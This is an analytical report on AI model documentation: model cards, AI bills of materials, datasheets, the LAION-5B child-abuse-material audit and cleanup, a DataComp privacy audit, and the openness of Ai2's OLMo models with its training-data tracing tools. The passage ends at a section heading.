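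Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card leads more people to download a model. They chose 42 models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for them, which averaged 596.5 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. As a control group, they randomly sampled 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged.

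They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. Because some models have vastly more downloads than others, they divided each model's weekly figure by its own average from before the change. They then fitted this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's adjusted downloads. T is 1 for a model with a new card and 0 for a control, and P is 1 after the change and 0 before it. β₁ covers any difference between the two groups at the start, and β₂ covers changes that affected all the models, such as a busy month on the site. β₃, the extra change among the models with new cards, estimates the cards' effect. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the new cards.

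In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the controls, so the cards had no apparent effect. In the second, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), and the controls showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the control group should account for events that affect every model. The experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads, partly because the second batch had only 16 models and a few unusual ones could have produced much of the rise.

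Downloads are also a poor measure of how well a card serves its purpose. They do not show whether anyone read the card, understood it or chose a more suitable model because of it, and an automated system may download the same model repeatedly. A good limitations section should sometimes persuade people not to use a model, which would have counted as a failure in this experiment.

### Nearly every popular model has a card in 2026

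In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. The 99.6% is not comparable with Liang and colleagues' 42.8%, because they counted every repository on the site, and most of the popular models in 2022 already had cards.

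Chae and colleagues measured the depth of each card by counting keywords from a list of AI risks by NIST, the US standards agency. They found at least one keyword about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and about harmful bias in 183. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts. The developer's identity predicted the counts better, as Meta's and Google's cards tended to have many of the keywords and Qwen's few. This suggests that each company has its own habits and that user demand has little influence on them. Liang and colleagues had found that the 100 most popular models had longer cards than the average model, at 521 words against 191. Both findings can be true because Chae and colleagues compared only models that were already popular.

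A keyword count shows whether a developer mentioned a subject, but not whether the developer tested anything or reported it truthfully. The sentence "We have not tested this model for bias" and a false claim to have removed all bias both contain the keyword "bias". Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", without stating what the developer had tested, what went wrong or which kinds of attack defeated the safeguards. Users cannot check such warnings or do much with them.

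Keyword searches can also miss information that a card contains. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards. Usage information appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. They graded each subject as detailed, mentioned only or absent, which is more informative than a keyword count. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design, test measures and computing needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, but often only superficially.

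Mamirov and colleagues then used three language models to grade the public documentation of 50 AI models, deciding by majority vote. The grading cost less than $3 in total. The largest gap was in reports of tests for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points. At this price, a hosting site could grade documentation routinely and show developers what was missing. But this method, like the keyword searches, can't check whether what a developer wrote is true. A developer could probably also learn to write documentation that scores well.

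### Bills of materials

Some of the same information can go into a form that software can read. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. After the xz backdoor was discovered, a company with good inventories could have searched them for the affected versions. An AI bill of materials extends the inventory to the datasets, earlier models and licences behind a model. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source tool from the security project OWASP to generate an AI bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads.

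The tool scores each inventory out of 100. It scores each of five categories of fields as (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × the category's weight, adds the results, and subtracts a penalty if important fields are missing. The average was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the inventories are, because 20 of the points are for four fields that describe the inventory itself, such as the file's format and serial number, and were always present. In the category for model-card information, the average was 19.51%.

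Erfan and colleagues report that the description field was present in 99.99% of the inventories, but only 211 of them (0.22%) had a description that was more than placeholder text. Some of the low figures may be due to errors in the tool's extraction. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although developers do write such statements in their cards, so it probably failed to extract them.

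These studies give very different impressions of how often developers document risks, because they looked at different models and counted different things.

| Study | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | All cards, October 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | The 100 most downloaded, October 2022 | A limitations section | 39% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any coverage of safety evaluation | About 65% |
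| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Technical limitations, as found by the tool | 16.74% |
| Erfan and colleagues | The same | A safety risk assessment, as found by the tool | 9.76% |

The most popular models are much better documented than the rest, at least by these measures. Someone who downloads a less popular model will probably find no description of its limitations.

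### Undisclosed lineage

A card may also leave out which other models a model was built from. Developers often start from somebody else's weights, and flaws in those weights can carry over. Liang and colleagues quote a card in which the developer warns that a model trained further from BERT, an earlier language model, may have BERT's biases. If a developer hides that a model was built from another, an inspector who has both sets of weights may still discover it by comparing them.

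The comparison does not work when a developer has trained a model on another model's outputs. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. Developers also use other models to write artificial training data or to judge which of two answers is better. The new model can pick up the older one's habits without containing any of its weights. Chae and colleagues call the result a "hidden heritage" problem. Users cannot tell whether a model's way of refusing requests, or its moral slant, comes from its own developer or from a model the card doesn't mention. They also cannot judge the risk of contamination, because if the older model was trained on a benchmark's questions, its outputs may have passed the answers on, and the new developer might not know.

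Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent. Both groups encountered undocumented base models. Publishers blamed incomplete documentation partly on time pressure and technical complexity. Users made up for it by running their own tests, comparing several sites and checking other people's opinions of a model. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most. Even so, only 25.0% of the users rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, compared with 48.8% of the publishers.

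Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that puts lineage ahead of benchmark scores. Developers would list the earlier models, artificial data, distillation and AI feedback that shaped a model, state where its safety training came from, and report how the model behaved under realistic misuse. They also suggest that developers sign their cards cryptographically and that hosting sites copy lineage information automatically when someone publishes a modified version. Mamirov and colleagues propose just 20 to 30 standard fields in a machine-readable format, because they argue that another long template would add to the confusion.

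Longer cards may not help. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They answer that those notices are for ordinary consumers, whereas people who read model cards have technical skills. That is a fair reply about whether readers can understand the cards, but the survey suggests that many technical users do not trace lineage very far. Developers might also disclose selectively to make their models look good. Chae and colleagues would address this with outside audits and checks by hosting sites.

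Automatic records would make lineage harder to misstate. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the files involved. Other systems use special hardware to attest to parts of the process. A developer who trained with such a system could not easily claim afterwards to have used a different dataset. But the record would not reveal whether another model had generated the dataset, because the hashes would still match. To find that out, outsiders would still need the developer's word or the data itself.

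### A card that users can act on

In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material, a task in which errors have serious consequences. Companies usually look for such images by comparing uploads with fingerprints of material that investigators have already verified, but this cannot find new images, so they also use classifiers. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer of such a classifier had published a card before. ROOST, which makes free safety software, was OpenAI's launch partner, so it is not a neutral source.

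OpenAI (2026) organised its classifier's model card much as Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, with sections on data, definitions, evaluation, performance by demographic group, intended uses and known limitations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier. Only approved organisations with a way to review flagged images and report them to the centre can use it. They access the classifier through an API and do not receive the weights.

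A company mainly has to decide where to set the threshold, the score above which the software flags an image. A lower threshold catches more abuse but sends more harmless images to human reviewers. The card gives figures on this trade-off, and ROOST notes that the card also explains why the share of flags that are correct can differ greatly between a test and a real platform. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of abusive images and 1% of harmless ones (these numbers are invented). If half the images in a test are abusive, about 99% of its flags are correct. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads contain 100 abusive images. The classifier flags 90 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A company that planned its review team around the test result would have far too few reviewers.

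Results from actual use are therefore valuable. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. At one early partner, fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Another company can expect the same percentage only if its users upload a similar mix of images.

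The results by group are the most troubling part of the card. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. An overall detection rate would have hidden this gap. A company that knows about it can lower its threshold and hire more reviewers, add a second classifier, or at least avoid treating an unflagged image as safe. OpenAI also reports in the card weaker results for the youngest children and says it had not tested the classifier on video, so a video platform would have to test it before relying on it.

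Mitchell is one of the article's authors. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They add that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are better or worse, because their developers publish no such results. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* offers an economic explanation. The developers of hundreds of general-purpose models compete for users, so they gained from being open about performance, whereas the few suppliers that dominate child-safety technology felt no such pressure. Competition may explain why popular models have cards, but it explains less about what the cards contain, since Chae and colleagues found almost no connection between a model's popularity and the depth of its card.

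Outsiders would find it very hard to check OpenAI's figures because they do not have the weights, and possessing the images needed for a test is a crime in most countries. According to ROOST, OpenAI uses the card to call for shared, independent benchmarks of these systems, and ROOST has begun its own research into their accuracy.

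## Datasheets and the outside inspection of LAION-5B

A model card may describe the training data in only a line or two. A datasheet is a separate and much longer document about the dataset itself. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues took the name from the electronics industry in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), shortly before Google introduced model cards. They wanted creators to think about a dataset while they could still change it, and users to know enough to choose a suitable one. Creators answer questions about seven stages of a dataset's life.

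| Stage | Some of the most telling questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did somebody create the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | Does it contain confidential, sensitive or disturbing data? Can anyone identify people in it? Does it depend on web links that may stop working? |
| Collection | How did the creators get the data? Did the people in it know and consent, and can they change their minds? |
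| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators remove or alter, and did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | For which tasks should nobody use the dataset? |
| Distribution | Under what licence can others have it, and do third parties have rights over it? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how do users hear about corrections? |

Gebru and colleagues worked on the questions for about a year and tested them with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them over the other stages. After comments from lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. Creators probably complete more of the form as a result, but none of the questions is directly about illegal material. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better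 Security* (2025) proposes a few extra questions about data security to fill another gap.

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the people writing them to reflect. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has its own shorter form, called the dataset card, with five recommended sections. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets on the site as of 16 March 2023. Of these, 10,054 had no card, 6,578 had an empty one, and 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with some text. Those 7,433 accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

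Even the popular cards had little on risks. In the top 100, descriptions of the dataset and its structure took up about 70% of the text, and the section on social impact, biases and limitations took up 2.1%. Yang and colleagues had five people give 150 randomly chosen cards scores out of 5. The cards averaged 2.92 for describing the dataset, but only 1.14 for guidance on using it and 1.21 for explaining how the creators had processed it, so users would often learn nothing from the card about what the creators had filtered out, or how.

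### What LAION documented

LAION-5B, a public index of about 5.85 billion image links and captions, had far better documentation than most datasets. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022. Hugging Face and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, sponsored the work.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built it. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and collected links to images that had alternative text, the description a web page gives for people who cannot see the image. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and calculated how well the two matched:

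s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the list for the image, v is the list for the text, and a higher s means a closer match. LAION-5B's creators kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of the roughly 50 billion candidates.

The CLIP filter tests whether a caption fits its picture, so a harmful picture with an accurate caption can pass. LAION used other automated filters to remove images it judged illegal. It kept and tagged other offensive images so that researchers could study them.

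The paper includes a completed datasheet with 59 answers, many of them frank. Schuhmann and colleagues disclose that the dataset contains sensitive personal data and sexually explicit, racist and abusive content, and that they did not notify the people in it. They advise against using the dataset in its existing form for any deployed product, calling such use "neither safe nor responsible". In another appendix they are more reassuring, and present the safety tags as grounds for confidence that a model trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images.

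The warnings had little effect. LAION chose a licence that permits commercial use, and developers trained Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset. The University of Washington had told LAION that the project did not need review by an ethics board, partly because the data was public, and the conference's ethics reviewers had found no serious issues.

### Checking images without looking at them

In September 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began investigating whether LAION-5B included child sexual abuse material, after someone outside Stanford reported suspicious content. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that concerns about the dataset had remained anecdotal until then, partly because searching for such material is illegal.

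The team submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and checks its fingerprint against those of known abuse images, which still match after small changes to the image. The team also compared exact hashes in LAION's records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for uncatalogued images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally examine such material, checked matches and likely new cases where possible. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content themselves and reported what they found to the authorised centres.

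Gizmodo reports 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed many of them, and LAION later reported 1,008 working links that Stanford had classed as abuse material or likely abuse material. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reports many hundreds of already known images, as well as new ones that outside parties verified.

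When its first users downloaded the dataset, it probably contained more abuse images than these figures show. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and Thiel expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than others. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team found.

### What a reader could have learned from the datasheet

The datasheet was enough to show that LAION-5B was risky. A reader could learn from it that the dataset's creators had scraped it from the open web without asking anyone, had relied on automated filters and had knowingly left disturbing images in. 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats the possibility that it contained abuse material.

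Asked how they had validated their collection methods, Schuhmann and colleagues mention manual inspection and statistics such as image size and caption length, but not comparing the images with lists of known abuse material. A specialist might also have noticed this omission. Thiel thinks that LAION could have filtered out all the known abuse images during collection if it had worked with a child-safety organisation.

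Readers of the datasheet could not have learned that abuse images had passed the filters, or how many, because its writers had not checked. Manual spot checks would have been almost useless. LAION eventually removed 2,236 suspected links, or about one in 2.6 million, so a random sample of 10,000 images would have had a 0.4% chance of including any of them. Investigators needed the whole dataset and a way to search it automatically.

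### Withdrawal and a cleaned version

LAION (2023) announced on 19 December, the day before Stanford published its report, that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers normally tell the affected organisation first so that it can act before the news spreads. LAION's complaint seems reasonable, since an earlier warning might have let it withdraw the datasets sooner.

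Thiel pointed out that an ordinary record of the corrections to the dataset would have amounted to a list of links to abuse material. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so that the suspected ones would not stand out.

LAION (2024) released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, and the Canadian Centre had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Stanford supplied more. LAION removed all 2,236 matches without opening any of the links. About 5.5 billion pairs remained, and users now had to state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading them. Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

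LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and argues that the count refutes claims of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for material on the lists. LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized or re-saved copies, and the lists don't include images that investigators haven't found yet. Thiel's higher estimate was partly a guess, but LAION's count does not refute it.

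A second outside group, Human Rights Watch (2024), found a different problem when it identified photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. These were ordinary personal photos that no list of illegal images would contain, so somebody had to look for them. LAION removed 399 links that the organisation had reported, although LAION could confirm private information behind only some of them.

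### Why the models did not change

Deleting an image from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Each training step starts from the weights left by the last, so the influence of any one image is mixed with that of all the others throughout the weights and cannot be deleted separately. A developer can retrain the model without the image, at great expense. Further training may suppress what the model learned from the image, but the developer then has to test whether it worked and whether users can undo it.

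Fortune (2023) reports that Stanford's recommendations included deleting or cleaning datasets derived from LAION-5B and ending distribution of an older version of Stable Diffusion. Ending distribution would be hard. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and considered these models, rather than the dataset, the main source of harm.

Retraining on clean data would not fully solve the problem either. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to check 7.94 million AI-generated images from three public datasets. It labelled 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe, for reasons such as violence, nudity or weapons. The researchers then trained the same image generator from scratch on versions of this data with different shares of unsafe images. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe images.

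| Unsafe share of the training images | Unsafe share of the generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Friedrich and colleagues describe the second row as a 17-fold amplification. This is misleading, because 16.6% of the output was already unsafe when the model was trained on no images labelled unsafe, and adding such images raised that by only about four percentage points. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data.

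The researchers also tested whether the classifier had missed too many unsafe images. They discarded every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 14.7% of the total, and the unsafe share of the output fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the model can combine harmless elements into something unsafe. A different text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt, reduced the share to 9.6%. Developers should still clean their data, since Friedrich and colleagues found that doing so caused no measurable loss of image quality, but they should not treat a clean dataset as evidence that the model is safe. The experiment does not show how much the abuse images in LAION-5B contributed to Stable Diffusion's behaviour.

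### An audit of LAION-5B's successor

In 2023 another group of researchers released DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image links and captions from the same web archive. People have downloaded it and related datasets more than two million times. Its creators acknowledged in their datasheet that CommonPool very probably contained sensitive data, and supplied a tool that blurs faces as users download the images.

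In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched the dataset for personal information and assessed the results against privacy law. They found credit card and passport numbers. They estimate that at least 136,000 images show résumés and that the blurring tool missed real faces in at least 100 million images.

The second estimate fits what the creators had already published. In their own test, the face detector found 90.53% of faces. At that rate, a dataset with a billion faces would have about 95 million unblurred ones. Readers of the documentation could not work out the number of missed faces without knowing how many faces there were. The blurring also created a new risk, because to make it work the creators published the position of every face they had detected, and anyone can use those positions to extract the faces instead. Users can also switch the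 blurring off.

### Open to inspectors and to everyone else

Stanford could investigate LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Thiel suspects that models trained on secret data have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot check. LAION makes a similar argument for openness, and Hong and colleagues' audit supports it.

Publishing LAION-5B also spread its contents. Anyone who downloaded all the images before the withdrawal probably has abuse material on their own disks, and LAION cannot recall those copies. LAION's public search tool let people look for pictures of themselves, but Hong and colleagues point out that it also let others gather information about them. When one person found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

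Even a careful study of open data can add to the risk. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) examines passages from Dolma, the open text collection used to train OLMo. People and language models labelled the passages for narrative qualities, and the researchers published the labels with the text. They warn that the labels could make violent passages and personal disclosures easier to find.

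A developer could avoid part of this dilemma by letting a child-protection organisation compare its private data with lists of known images, which does not require publishing the data. Such matching would not have found the Australian and Brazilian children's photos or the résumés, because inspectors found those by looking for things that were on no list. The public summary of training data that the EU AI Act requires would not be enough for either kind of check. Thiel wants closed datasets to be open to public audit as well, but told Hendrix that the developers of newer versions of Stable Diffusion disclosed less about the training data, although those versions had better safeguards.

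## OLMo, a model released with its data, code and checkpoints

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit organisation in Seattle, publishes the training data, code, logs and checkpoints of its OLMo language models. Outsiders can therefore search the training data and, if they can pay for the computation, train the models again. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the Olmo 3 family (the name is now spelled with fewer capitals) was released on 20 November 2025 and updated to version 3.1 that December. Ai2's latest release, from 30 November 2026, is Olmicro, a set of five much smaller models. A successor to Olmo 3 is on the way, as *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software as one of the core systems behind the next generation.

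### What Ai2 publishes

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2 first trained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. It then trained them on another 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a stage with long documents. Post-training turned these base models into assistants. In post-training, a model imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

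Ai2 publishes the data for every stage, including the larger pools from which it selected the text (9 trillion tokens for the first stage). It also offers a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power. The code covers data processing, training and testing, and includes a tool for finding benchmark questions in the training data.

Training the first 32-billion-weight "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 graphics processors (GPUs). At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $2.75 million, not counting the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. Version 3.1 took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about $226,000 at the same price.

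The table compares it with Qwen3-32B, which was a leading open-weight model of the same size when Olmo 3 came out. The scores are from Ettinger and colleagues.

| | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published | Published |
| Base model, before post-training | Published | Withheld |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Published | Withheld, described in general terms |
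| Data-processing and training code | Published | Withheld |
| Training logs | Published | Withheld |
| Training tokens | About 6 trillion | About six times as many |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Olmo scored higher on seven of the 16 tests and Qwen on nine. Ai2 chose and ran the tests, so the results may slightly favor its own model, but Olmo was clearly not far behind Qwen even though Ai2 published everything. Both models date from 2025 and are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

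Olmicro is for people who study how models learn. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, all made with the same recipe, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. The largest model averages 56.5 on Ai2's own test suite, against 56.7 for SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as much data. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026) notes that this model is weaker than Qwen2.5 3B at mathematics and code. It also points out that Ai2 reports mathematics results for post-trained versions of the models but has published neither those versions nor the code that made them.

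### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so the data is of little use without a way to search it. Jiacheng Liu, who led the development of OLMoTrace, says in *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) that Hugging Face's search does not work on a dataset of a dozen terabytes. Liu had earlier helped build infini-gram, a search engine for exact strings of text. OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to show which parts of a model's answer appear word for word in the training data.

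Infini-gram relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the software goes to the middle of the list, sees whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, and discards the other half. With five trillion positions, it needs about 43 such steps. OLMoTrace then works through an answer as follows:

1. It starts at each token of the answer in turn and looks up everything from there to the end. The data rarely contains the whole remainder, but the search ends at the place in the list where it would be, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with it. A single search therefore finds the longest match from that token.
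2. It discards matches that begin or end in the middle of a word, run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
3. It keeps only the rarest matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To estimate rarity, it multiplies together how often each token occurs in the data.
4. It fetches up to ten documents for each remaining match, merges overlapping matches, and puts first the documents whose wording is closest to the user's question and the answer as a whole.

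Suppose a model writes, "At the end of the day, engineers still admire Smeaton's Eddystone lighthouse." The training data contains "At the end of the day" and "Smeaton's Eddystone lighthouse", but no longer part of the sentence. If the six words of the first phrase each make up about one word in 100, its score is (1/100)⁶, or 10⁻¹². If the three words of the second each make up one in a million, its score is 10⁻¹⁸. The second phrase is shorter but much rarer, so OLMoTrace would highlight it first and might show the user a page on the history of engineering. (The frequencies are invented.)

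The user can then check whether the page supports what the model wrote. But the match does not prove that the page caused the answer, meaning that the model would have answered differently if Ai2 had left the page out. The phrase may be in 500 other documents, of which the user sees ten. The model could also have put the phrase together from separate mentions of Smeaton and the lighthouse. Or it may have learned the fact from a French article that shares no phrase with the answer, which OLMoTrace would miss. A long, distinctive match is better evidence that the model memorised the text, though it still may not identify which copy.

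Other methods try to estimate influence directly. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) used gradients, the quantities that drive training, to estimate how strongly each training document affected the smaller Olmo 3 model's predictions on a test. The estimates for single documents were too noisy to use, so the researchers combined them into 576 groups by topic and format. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, the main result was that dialogue-rich writing about relationships between people had an outsized influence on social reasoning. The researchers then made the model "unlearn" some of the text. Unlearning literature lowered its score on a social reasoning test more than unlearning randomly chosen text did. This is causal evidence, but Riedl calls it only partial, and unlearning is a rough substitute for retraining without the text.

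### What the data and checkpoints revealed

The most useful discovery so far concerns safety. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They tested which features differed between the preferred and rejected answers, and so predicted what a model would learn from the pairs. Their reasoning starts from a known result about training of this kind:

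π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π* is the probability after ideal training. The reward r measures how good the answer is, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the original. Any trait that is more common in preferred answers adds to the reward, whether or not anybody intended it to. If compliance adds 0.2 and β is 0.1, training makes compliant answers e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to otherwise equal answers that don't comply.

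Preference training on Dolci improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs of answers in the data, in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not. The method also showed that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for.

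Someone with only the weights from before and after this step could have measured the increase in harmful answers but not traced it to these examples. Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether such data can cause these changes by rewriting examples for 5% of the prompts to show a chosen trait, such as overconfidence. A Llama model trained on them picked up the trait. Adjusting the data, the prompts, the reward or the model's internal activity during training greatly reduced most of these traits.

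Open data also helps researchers rule out contamination. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning with spurious rewards improved models' test scores as much as correct rewards did. One explanation is that the models' earlier training data included the test questions, but outsiders could not check because the developers had not published that data. For their own experiments, Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the reinforcement learning data and the data from earlier training stages.

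Researchers can also use checkpoints to study when a model learns something. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of a smaller OLMo 2 model to find when linguistic information appears. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity at each checkpoint and checks when the probe starts to succeed. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows language learning through Olmo 3's stages in a similar way. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it yet.

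### How open must a model be for science?

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, are unsuitable for most research on language models. They give three reasons:

- The company can change the model. On one test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the versions of March and June 2023. Both of the GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can repeat the work.
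- A service is more than a model. Hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools may affect an answer, and researchers cannot tell which part deserves the credit.
- Researchers see only text. They usually cannot ask how probable the model considers two given sentences, which is a better test of its grammar than asking it to judge them.

Published weights solve most of these problems, because researchers can keep a fixed copy, run it without the extra parts and read off its probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues therefore consider weights enough for testing and comparing models. They think studies of a model's internal mechanisms sometimes need more than the weights, and that questions about the effect of training data often require the data or checkpoints.

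Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They advise social scientists to start with small, open models because others must be able to replicate the findings. They are also wary of choosing a model by its benchmark scores. They cite a recheck of seven reinforcement learning papers that found the reported gains came from understating how well the models had done beforehand. Checks like that need a fixed copy of the model but not its training data.

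The best models are often closed. Michaelov and colleagues answer this objection by saying that scientists can still use such models to show that a task is possible, or to produce something others can verify, such as a mathematical proof. They also accept closed models in studies of how people use AI, since those are the products people use.

They are too generous when they say in their summary, without qualification, that weights are enough for testing. They themselves warn that unknown overlap between training and test data can distort results. With the weights, a researcher can establish that a model scores 90% on a published exam. To conclude that it can solve new problems of the same kind, the researcher also needs to check whether the training data contains the exam, or to write new questions.

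### Why a second run gives different weights

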